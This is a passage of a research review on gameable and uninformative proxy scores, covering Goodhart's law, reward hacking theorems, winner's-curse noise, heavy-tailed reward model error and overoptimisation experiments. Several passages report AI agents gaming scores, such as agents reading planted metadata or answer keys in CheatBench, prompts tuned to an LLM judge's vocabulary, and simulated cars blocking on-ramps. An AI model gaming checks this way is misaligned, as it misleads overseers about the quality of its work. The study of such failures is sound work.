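# Proxy Scores That Can Be Gamed or Tell Nothing Apart, and the Limits of Checking an Objective Automatically

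## What a proxy score is and two ways it can fail

A proxy score is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they want but cannot measure directly. Schools use exam marks as a proxy for learning, and hospitals use length of stay as a proxy for efficient care. Developers of artificial intelligence use proxy scores to train systems, choose between versions and compare their systems with those of rivals. A proxy score can fail in two ways. It is *gameable* if a candidate can raise it without improving what people want. It is *uninformative* if candidates that differ in what people want receive the same score or random scores.

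Researchers study how the effects of these failures differ, what signs each failure leaves, and to what extent software alone can determine whether a system has met an objective.

The *intended property* is whatever people want from a system, whether or not anyone can measure it. An *optimiser* is any process that searches for higher scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three such processes for language models, the programs behind chatbots. Training changes the model's internal parameters. Selection draws several answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. Prompt revision changes the standing instructions that the model receives with every task. An AI agent, a model that works through a task with tools such as a file system or a web browser, also acts as an optimiser when it revises its work to get a higher score.

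Proxy scores have different names depending on their use. A *reward* is a score used in training to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme that developers use to compare systems. An *LLM judge* is a large language model that grades outputs, usually against a written rubric. A *held-out test* is one that the optimiser has neither seen nor received scores from. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, treats benchmarks and training rewards as related problems because both involve drawing conclusions about a target from a proxy for it.

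Designers often adopt a proxy because it correlated with the target in past data. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that this is weak evidence because the correlation describes only one reference set of outcomes. The policy with the highest expected score may not have the highest expected value, since choosing by the score can change how the score relates to the target, and other people may adapt to the metric.

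The best-known warning of this kind came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to target whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily, and the relationships broke down. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities try to use it for control. Radix UK's *Big data* quotes him calling this "a throwaway line in a speech". According to Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), the American psychologist Donald Campbell had noticed the problem earlier and independently. Campbell's law holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. The most familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes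 a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), on audit in British universities.

People mostly quote these laws when discussing gaming, and one of Campbell's examples is a case of it. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the pupils the answers to test items. In Strathern's example, no one had to cheat for the measure to get worse. As an upper second-class degree became the result everyone expected, it became a poorer guide to the differences between students.

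### Four programs under three scores

Suppose a company wants a program that reads invoices. It has four candidates, whose true quality on a scale from 0 to 10 is 2, 5, 7 and 9. The company cannot see those numbers. It sees only a score for each program, and it picks the program with the highest score.

| Program | True quality | Gameable score | Constant score | Noisy score, Monday | Noisy score, Tuesday |
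|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| D | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| **Quality of the program chosen** | | **2** | **5.75 on average** | **5** | **2** |

The gameable score counts correct answers on ten sample invoices. Programs B, C and D read the invoices. Program A can read almost nothing, but it contains a copied list of the ten answers, so it gets full marks and the company buys the worst program. On a held-out test of ten new invoices, it would have scored about 2 out of 10.

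The constant score comes from a checker that gives 8 to any program whose output has the right layout. All four programs tie, so the company has to pick one at random, which gives an average quality of 5.75, the mean of the four. The noisy score comes from an LLM judge whose marks depend mostly on chance, so B wins on Monday and A wins on Tuesday. If the marks still depend slightly on quality, the winners' average quality over many days will be a little above 5.75.

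The company therefore gains nothing from comparing programs with an uninformative score, while a gameable score can leave it worse off than drawing lots. The gameable score's result also looks more convincing, because there is a clear winner. A larger pool of candidates widens this difference. Under the constant score, choosing from four hundred programs from the same source gives the same result on average as choosing from four, but under the gameable score the larger pool is more likely to contain a program like A. Wahi makes this point about selection among a model's answers, where more samples can bring up rarer scoring errors.

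The order of the scores matters here, not their size. Wahi gives the example of a score that equals true quality plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the company would still choose D because adding a constant doesn't change the order.

Noise also tends to inflate the winner's score. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write the simplest case as M = G + noise, where M is the proxy and G the goal. Choosing the candidate with the highest M selects partly for G and partly for luck, so the winner tends to be worse than its score suggests. If quality and noise both follow bell curves of equal width, a candidate that scores ten points above the average is, on average, only five points better than the average. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional effect and regard it as unavoidable for any inexact measure. Their other categories describe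 ways a score can rise without progress toward the goal. In the extremal case, selection pushes candidates into a range where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal case, the person in charge intervenes and breaks that relationship, as a teacher does by altering grades. In the adversarial case, someone with different aims causes the failure.

### Why a score may fail to separate candidates

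A proxy score can fail to tell candidates apart when they all score near the maximum. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, lists 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench, where a better model could not score higher.

A proxy score can also fail to separate models at the bottom of its range. On questions with four options, blind guessing earns about 25%, and a model that has learned a little may score no higher. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that on some benchmarks, language models beat chance only when trained with a great deal of computing power. A developer who compares two small models on such a benchmark learns nothing about which is better.

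In the middle of the scale, the differences between candidates' scores may be smaller than the noise, the variation that would appear if someone scored the same candidate again. Heineman and colleagues measured a similar kind of noise by scoring successive checkpoints of a single model, which are versions saved during training. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, moved within a range of 1.7 percentage points, so a one-point lead there is weak evidence of a real difference.

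They then defined a benchmark's signal as the gap between its highest and lowest scores, divided by the mean score, and its noise as the standard deviation over the final checkpoints, also divided by the mean. To test whether these measures were useful, they took models trained on 25 different collections of text and measured how often the ranking of small models matched the ranking of larger models trained on the same collections. The ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the rankings matched, while neither signal nor noise alone correlated closely with it.

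The signal-to-noise ratio is good for finding ties and noise but useless against gaming. On the ten sample invoices, program A scores 10 every time, and the four programs' scores are widely spread. With zero noise, the ratio is infinite.

A score may also vary consistently with something irrelevant. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) addresses this problem in algorithms that make predictions about people. Since nobody can observe the ideal target, evaluators check the algorithm against a reasonable proxy. They may then approve an algorithm that also strongly predicts something it should not, such as race or gender. Good agreement with the acceptable proxy does not rule this out, so evaluators also have to test how well the algorithm predicts the unacceptable one.

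### The same score with different candidates

An optimiser can exploit a score that responds to something irrelevant. Wahi describes a production system in which an LLM judge graded the reasons a model gave for its findings. When the model's prompt was revised to use the judge's preferred vocabulary, the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not change. Such a judge might only blur real differences among models that have never picked up the vocabulary, but once an optimiser finds it, the pass rate can rise without any improvement in the work.

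Noise can also let people game a score. If the noise follows a bell curve, someone who submits the same program ten times and keeps the best mark will score, on average, about one and a half standard deviations above the program's mean mark, without improving the program.

The same proxy can be uninformative for today's candidates and gameable by tomorrow's. Suppose a set of problems is so hard that every current model scores zero. The benchmark separates none of them and may look harmless, until an agent that can search the file system finds the answer key and scores 100%. A gameable score can also be informative at first. In the table, the gameable score ranks programs B, C and D perfectly if A is left out, so a company that had tested only those three would have had good reason to trust it. Whether a proxy can be gamed depends on which candidates an optimiser can reach, and theorists have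 shown that a proxy must meet strict conditions if no candidate is to be able to game it.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much cheating depends on the candidate being scored. It sets AI agents difficult tasks in which the context makes clear that honest work is expected, and most of the tasks contain a planted opportunity to cheat. In one, the agent has to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, but the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. An agent that reads the file can answer perfectly without any skill at geography. Of the nine agents tested, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall cheating rate (11.2%) and Grok 4.7 the highest (77.9%). On matched tasks, earlier models cheated less even when they had found the opportunity. Because the researchers planted most of the opportunities, these rates measure how readily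 agents take one, not how many ordinary benchmarks contain one.

There is a reasonable argument that good proxies are seldom gameable. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), which concerns algorithms that make decisions about people, observes that a proxy with few errors is usually accurate because its link to what it measures is hard or impossible to break. For example, a weightlifting test is hard to pass without strength. A proxy can be both accurate and gameable only if the link is nearly perfect yet incidental, like two people's choice of a meeting place. This seems right for many decisions about people, but it depends heavily on the link being hard to break. Software that can try thousands of variants, or open a file that no human applicant could reach, may break it with almost no effort.

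### Verification and validation

Engineers have long distinguished verification from validation, and the distinction bears on what any automatic check can establish. *Verification* means checking that something meets a stated objective, and *validation* means checking that the objective captures what people wanted. NASA's *Product Validation* describes the difference as whether "the product was done right" and whether "the right product was done".

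A customer orders a bookcase for an attic and gives the carpenter a drawing that specifies a height of 180 centimetres. The carpenter builds it to the millimetre, and it passes when checked with a tape measure. But when the customer carries it upstairs, the sloping ceiling leaves room for only 160 centimetres. The carpentry is sound, but the drawing was wrong, and measuring the bookcase against the drawing could not have revealed the error.

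The same happens with much larger projects. NASA warns that systems sometimes complete verification and then fail validation, with long delays and extensive rework. It mostly recommends involving people, by talking to the users early and often and having the system's future operators try it in the setting where they will use it. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011), in a presentation to systems engineers, apply both checks to the requirements themselves. They verify a requirement by checking whether it is correct and complete as written, and validate it by checking whether it represents the customer's need.

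In the invoice example, checking that program A answered all ten samples correctly is verification, and a few lines of code can do it. Checking whether ten correct answers mean that a program can read invoices is validation. The research group Epoch AI has tried something like this with benchmarks, by giving models tasks from its own daily work and grading them by the standard it applies to its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met that standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's benchmark index. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers an earlier round of the exercise, attributes the gap between benchmarks and real work partly to the choice of benchmark tasks that are easy to grade, and partly to developers training models to the benchmark. It also notes that this kind of evaluation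 takes more work than most standard benchmarks.

A verifier can take over part of the job once someone has done the validating. If someone had first gone up to the attic to measure the ceiling, the customer could have written "must fit under a 160-centimetre ceiling" on the drawing, and checking with a tape measure would have revealed the mistake.

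## Theory: which proxies an optimiser can game

In the invoice example, the gameable score ranked programs B, C and D correctly and failed only because program A was also for sale. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) looked for scores that could not fail in this way. They studied reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of them. They proved that if the system can vary its behaviour freely, the only scores safe from gaming are those that rank every possible behaviour exactly as the true goal does and those that give every behaviour the same mark.

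### What makes a pair of rewards gameable

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A *reward function* attaches a number to each action in each situation, and a policy's value is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards usually counting for less. Skalse and colleagues compare a true reward with a proxy over some set of policies. They call the two rewards *hackable* if the set contains policies π₁ and π₂ such that

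proxy value of π₁ < proxy value of π₂, and true value of π₁ > true value of π₂.

A proxy is hackable if there is even one pair of policies, π₁ and π₂, where switching from π₁ to π₂ raises the proxy score but lowers the true reward. Ties do not count, so a proxy that gives a good policy and a bad one the same score may still be unhackable. A constant reward is therefore unhackable, and Skalse and colleagues call it *trivial*.

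The running example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe because, although the robot may skip the kitchen, it can never score higher with a worse set of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is not safe, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in importance also depends on the rooms' values. Counting rooms works if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, since any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, it is worth more than the other two together, and counting rooms becomes gameable. Roughly, a designer can safely leave things out as long as they matter no more in total than any single thing that stays in.

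### Why nearly right is not enough

So far the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also clean a room with some probability, a proxy that was safe can become gameable, although neither reward has changed. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, while another cleans only the attic, 60% of the time. The proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom gives the first policy 0.5 and the second 0.6, but the owner values them at 1.5 and 0.6.

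The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set. Any two reward functions that are non-trivial and unhackable on such a set must rank its policies identically. An open set contains, around each of its policies, every policy whose action probabilities are only slightly different. The set of all policies, including those that act at random, contains an open set.

Suppose an agent can bring about outcome a, b or c, with true values of 1, 0.5 and 0 and proxy values of 1, 0.4 and 0. The proxy ranks the outcomes correctly and is off by 0.1 on b. But if the agent brings about a 45% of the time and c 55% of the time, its expected proxy value is 0.45, which is higher than the 0.4 for b. Its expected true value is also 0.45, which is lower than the 0.5 for b. An agent that switches from b to this mix has gamed the proxy.

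The reason can be seen in a triangle with the outcomes a, b and c at its corners. Each point is a mix of the three, nearer to a corner the more often that outcome occurs. A mix's value is the average of the outcomes' values, weighted by how often they occur, so mixes with equal true value lie on a straight line, and the lines for different values are parallel. Mixes with equal proxy scores lie on a different set of parallel lines. The true-value line through b meets the side between a and c at 50% a, and the proxy line through b meets it at 40% a. Every mix in the wedge between these two lines scores higher than b on the proxy but has a lower true value.

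Two lines through the same point either coincide or cross, and wherever they cross inside the triangle, there is a wedge containing real mixes. There is no wedge only if the two sets of lines are parallel and rise in the same direction, which means that the two rewards rank every mix alike. If a scores 1 and c scores 0, then b must score exactly 0.5. A constant proxy has no lines, since every mix ties. Over a set like this, the theorem therefore implies that an inexact proxy is either gameable or completely uninformative.

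In a larger problem the coordinates are *visit counts*, the expected number of times a policy takes each action in each situation. A policy's value is the sum of these counts multiplied by the rewards, so the lines become flat surfaces and the argument carries over. One step is harder because averaging two policies' action probabilities does not average their visit counts. For example, someone walking down a corridor who tosses a coin at every step behaves very differently from someone who tosses it once and then keeps going left or right. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proves that small changes in the action probabilities can move the visit counts in every direction open to them, so the wedge still contains real policies.

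Considering only good policies does not help, because the set of policies whose value is within any fixed margin of the best still contains an open set. The same is true of the set of policies that are nearly, but not fully, deterministic.

### Finite sets, and safety by merging

The theorem does not apply to finite sets of policies. For any finite set, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is a proxy that no policy in the set can game, and that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Gradually changing the true reward into its negative reverses every ranking, so each pair of unequal policies must tie at some point along the way. The proxy is the reward at the first tie, which scores some unequal policies equally but has not yet reversed any ranking.

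*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a gap in this proof. With only two policies, the first tie makes the reward constant. The same happens whenever the policies' visit counts all lie on one line. The result holds outside that case.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy a *simplification* if it treats some outcomes of different true value as equal, keeps the true reward's ties and reverses none of its rankings. Suppose the agent must pick a, b or c outright, and the proxy gives them 1, 0 and 0. No choice can game this proxy, because a still ranks first, but the proxy no longer distinguishes b from c. If the agent may mix outcomes again, it can game the proxy. Bringing about a one time in ten and c otherwise scores 0.1, which beats b's 0, but its true value is 0.1 against b's 0.5. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), a workshop version of the same work, proves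 the stronger result that even if an agent may mix only two of three unequally valued policies at a time, every simplification gives all the policies the same score.

A designer cannot freely choose which policies a proxy scores equally. In a system with two situations and two actions, there are four policies that never act at random, and giving any three of them the same score forces the fourth to have that score too.

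A company choosing among four finished programs is in the finite case, and a coarse pass mark may work well for it. But training usually adjusts a model's probabilities by small amounts in many directions, which is much closer to the conditions of the main theorem.

### What noise does to the winner

The theorem shows that a bad move exists, and Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law describe how a search comes to make one. In their extremal example, a wind gauge reads too low when the wind exceeds the gauge's design limit. In their causal example, someone builds many windmills on a windy site and so slows the wind. Their adversarial example is the story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The regressional case can arise from noise alone, without an exploit or an opponent, and one can calculate its size.

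If all the candidates are equally good, the winner is the luckiest, and its score exceeds its true quality by the largest of the noise terms. For noise that follows a bell curve, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the expected size of that largest term as 1.03 standard deviations for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. For 150 candidates it is about 2.6. Suppose each of 150 models has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly on a 100-question test. The noise then has a standard deviation of four points, and the best of the 150 will score around 90%. That model is no better than the others, and its expected score on a new test is 80%.

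This bonus grows slowly with the number of candidates. For n candidates it never exceeds √(2 log n) standard deviations. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this standard bound to analyse selection among a model's answers. With a million equally good candidates, the bonus would be only about 4.9 standard deviations.

If the candidates do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Let s be the standard deviation of their true values and e that of the noise. On average, the real share of the winner's lead over the field is s²/(s² + e²), which is never negative but is close to zero when the candidates barely differ. In some experiments, true performance first rises and then falls as selection gets harder. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) concludes that bell-curve noise can explain why the winner falls short of its score but not why true performance falls, so something else must be wrong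 with the proxy.

Noise can do damage, however, when a system compares new versions with its current one. Hu and Tang studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model writes four new versions and keeps the best one if it outscores the current version on a small test. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements. In their mathematical model, if every rewrite is slightly harmful and noise hides the harm, the system keeps accepting rewrites and its performance gradually falls, even though its log shows repeated gains.

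The formula was fairly accurate on real runs. For changes accepted in the first round with a 16-question test, Hu and Tang measured an average overstatement of 9.1 points, and the formula predicted 9.0, although it missed by several points in individual settings. By the end of the runs, scores exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points with the 16-question test and by 1 to 5 points with a 256-question test. Adding test questions reduces this kind of error, but it would not have helped against program A's copied answers if those answers covered the new questions too.

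### Errors with heavy tails

Bell-curve noise is mild because large errors are extremely rare. Some quantities, such as financial returns, are *heavy-tailed*, meaning the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome of optimising a proxy can depend on whether its errors are heavy-tailed.

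They write the score as true value plus error. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value's own tail is sufficiently lighter, then selecting for very high scores stops helping. As the score threshold rises, the average true value of the outputs above it falls back to the average of all outputs, because an extremely high score almost always comes from an extremely large error. Choosing by this score ends up no better than choosing at random, as with the constant score in the invoice example, even though the chosen outputs score very high.

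Much chatbot training uses a *reward model*, a model trained on human preferences to score outputs. To guard against errors in these scores, developers subtract a penalty when the chatbot's behaviour moves away from that of the original model. The penalty is usually the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed error.

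For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1 in t². Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a million outputs. A policy that produces them once in a thousand outputs raises its average score by about one point or more, and its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.006. If it instead produces scores above a million once in a million outputs, it still gains at least about a point, and the divergence falls to about 0.00001. A policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original, and its true value need not improve at all.

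If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, the true value of the best policy instead grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that true value has no ceiling. Kwa and colleagues therefore tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of token sequences, some random and some written by a chatbot. They also searched deliberately for sequences with high scores. Most of the score distributions looked close to a bell curve, though one was ambiguous. The search found high-scoring sequences, but these were so improbable that producing one of them 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only 0.026, at a divergence of about 13.

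That is reassuring about tails, but other researchers have seen true performance fall when they optimised reward models of this general type. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of the true value, and they give an example. True value follows a standard bell curve. The error is zero for outputs more than one standard deviation from the average, and for the rest it follows a bell curve twice as wide. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores come almost entirely from middling outputs with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true value of the selected outputs approaches 0 as selection gets harder. The limit is actually 1, because the better of the middling outputs need a slightly smaller error to reach a given score, but either way harder selection stops producing better outputs.

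*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) examines errors that depend on the true value. In one case, optimising the proxy drives the true goal towards zero because large errors tend to go with low true value, and the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. The weight of the tail therefore doesn't by itself determine whether an optimiser can game a proxy unless errors are independent of the true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is unlikely in practice.

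### How often a search meets the bad region

Skalse and colleagues' theorem is about the worst case. A proxy counts as gameable if it conflicts with the true reward on even one pair of policies, however rare such pairs are and however little harm they do. The proxy in the three-outcome example is gameable by this definition but almost harmless. If we draw two mixes at random, with every mix equally likely, the proxy ranks the worse one higher only one time in thirty. No move that raises the proxy can lower the true value by as much as 0.1. An optimiser that fully maximises the proxy ends at outcome a, which also has the highest true value.

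Skalse and colleagues accept this, writing that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts conflicts that no search is likely to find. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes might in principle neglect the dishes and solve climate change, which would earn a low score but have a high true value. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the hackability of a pair of rewards does not determine whether the trained policy does good or harm.

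The chance that a search finds an exploit depends partly on how many answers it samples because, as Wahi noted, larger samples turn up rarer errors. For example, an exploit that occurs once in 10,000 of a model's answers has a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 100 and a 63% chance in a sample of 10,000.

This makes small trials a poor guide to large ones. *Whether or Where?* (2026) compares a harmless scorer with one that is identical except for a rare, badly behaved error. If true quality runs from 0 to 1 and the error affects one answer in 100,000, the average quality of the answers the two scorers select differs by no more than 0.01 for up to 1,000 draws. With enough draws, the flawed scorer can lose the entire benefit of selection. Halving the error rate doubles the number of draws over which the difference is guaranteed to stay that small.

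### Measuring harm against a reference policy

If the harm depends on where a search starts and how far it goes, a definition of gaming should account for both. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider Skalse and colleagues' condition far too strict for real proxies. They require only that the proxy and the true reward be positively correlated over the situations and actions that occur under a *reference policy*, some familiar pattern of behaviour such as human driving. In their definition, gaming occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy.

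One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. Cars trained to maximise it learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic moving fast but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Human drivers rarely do this, so the correlation between speed and journey time in normal driving didn't account for it.

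The definition leads to a guarantee. Let r be the correlation under the reference policy, and measure each reward in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The term χ² (chi-squared) is large when the new policy often does things that the reference policy rarely does. A high score is good evidence of real improvement only if the new policy reaches it by doing things that the reference policy often does. The guarantee does not cover anything that the reference policy never does.

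In the earlier example, if the reference policy picks outcomes a, b and c a third of the time each, the correlation between the proxy and the true value is 0.993. For a policy that always picks a, χ² is 2, and the formula guarantees a gain in true value of at least 0.467. The actual gain is 0.5. By this definition the policy has not gamed the proxy, although the proxy is hackable according to Skalse and colleagues.

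The remedy is therefore to maximise the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Unlike the usual penalty in chatbot training, which compares only the probabilities of actions, this one accounts for the situations to which those actions lead. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy in its actions but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues tried both penalties in five settings. The table gives the true reward in each setting, where higher is better.

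| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes (toy grid) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
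| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Every policy trained without a penalty did worse than the reference policy it was supposed to improve on, while every policy trained with the χ² penalty did better, although in the pandemic simulation the χ² penalty recovered only a small part of the gain from training on the true reward. In the chatbot setting, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. There is no distinction between actions and situations in that setting, so the two penalties differ only in their formula.

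These results somewhat overstate how well the remedy would work in practice, because each figure comes from the penalty strength that worked best, and a developer who cannot see the true reward has to guess that strength. The theory gives a formula for the recommended strength, but the formula includes r, which also requires some knowledge of the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also do not promise improvement. A strong enough penalty keeps the policy near the reference, which avoids gaming but may achieve little else.

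### When maximising a proxy does harm

A correlation can break down for many reasons, and one of the most common is that the proxy leaves out something that competes for the same resources. In the philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines when this does harm, starting from a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020). In the model, the state of the world is a list of features, all of them good, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The proxy covers only some of the features. If an optimiser settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value, because if one were any higher, the optimiser could lower it and use the freed resources to raise the score.

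Suppose the features are happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can be negative. True value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has both features at about 3.32, for a true value of 6.64. Maximising the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of 4.25. This is a loss of 1.75 if both features started at 3, but a gain of 0.25 if both started at 2, even though beauty falls to zero.

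Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argued that over-optimisation is guaranteed under a mathematical condition called compactness. Neth objects that they show only that harm would follow if some omitted feature could fall low enough, and in the example beauty cannot fall below zero. The condition also excludes any true value with a limit on how bad things can get, but proxies can do harm in such cases too.

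Neth proposes two conditions in its place. *Minimal Balance* holds when every state with the highest true value keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome. *Actual Balance* is more demanding. It holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum now and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. The world that starts at 3 and 3 meets this condition, unlike the world that starts at 2 and 2. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department may gain by publishing many more papers that are somewhat less significant, but no number of papers will make up for losing all significance.

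Like Laidlaw and colleagues, Neth judges an optimiser by comparison with what people already had, which seems the more useful standard for deciding whether to use a proxy at all. Actual Balance also helps identify the risky cases, where things are already going fairly well and the score leaves out much of what makes them go well. But the results describe where optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there, so a proxy may do good for a long time before that point.

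For this reason Neth favours optimising for a while and stopping when things get worse. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because it requires knowing whether true value is rising or falling. People usually adopt a proxy because they cannot measure true value directly, and the damage may take time to appear or have some other cause.

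## Training experiments in which the true goal is known

Researchers can get around this difficulty in an experiment by choosing the true goal themselves. They pick a reward they can compute, treat it as what people want, and train a system only on an imperfect proxy for it. They then plot both rewards over the course of training to see whether the true reward still rises as the proxy score does.

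### A true reward that rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a developer can optimise a chatbot against a reward model before the chatbot gets worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

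They optimised against each proxy both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. They measured the distance from the original chatbot as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for a thousand answers and 10 for sixty thousand. The gold reward, measured as a gain over the original chatbot, followed two simple curves:

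selection: gold gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β log d)

α sets how steeply the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly that rise slows. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold gain under selection peaks at d = 2, or about 150 answers, and falls to zero at d = 4, or about 24 million answers. The second formula can't hold very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

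Gao and colleagues chose the selection formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which is the only score a developer would normally see.

Larger proxies and more comparisons generally gave higher gold rewards. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, but it did not game the proxy more, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty let the chatbot reach a higher proxy score at a given distance, with no measurable benefit to the gold reward. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

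Some proxies in the same experiments were nearly uninformative. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices, and optimising against them barely improved the gold reward. Gao and colleagues also left out two very small reward models because their accuracy was near chance and they did not fit the trend. The rise and fall in gold reward therefore describes proxies that were accurate enough to improve it at first.

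They could not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposed one. Its experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, the researchers found the number of answers, up to 8,192, at which selection gave the highest gold reward. That peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies M by 500 but √(log M) by only 1.4.

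For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, almost as much, so the experiment shows that returns diminish sharply but doesn't settle the exact formula. The pattern persisted when noise changed about a third of the labels. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, a developer should let the KL divergence grow only as fast as log M, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to guide a longer search. The theory doesn't specify exactly where to stop, and Aouad and colleagues located each peak by looking at the gold reward.

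### How often the true reward falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues looked for the same rise and fall in small simulated worlds, such as grids, trees and randomly generated networks of situations. For each world, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then made ten proxies by mixing the two in different proportions. They optimised each proxy harder and harder. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. That figure depends on how they mixed the rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

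Their explanation uses the visit counts from the previous section. Imagine the available policies are the points of a square room. The proxy rises by 1 for each metre east and by 0.5 for each metre north. The true reward also rises by 1 for each metre east but falls by 0.2 for each metre north. The quickest way to raise the proxy is to walk mostly east and slightly north, which also raises the true reward. At the east wall, the only way to keep raising the proxy is to walk north, which lowers the true reward.

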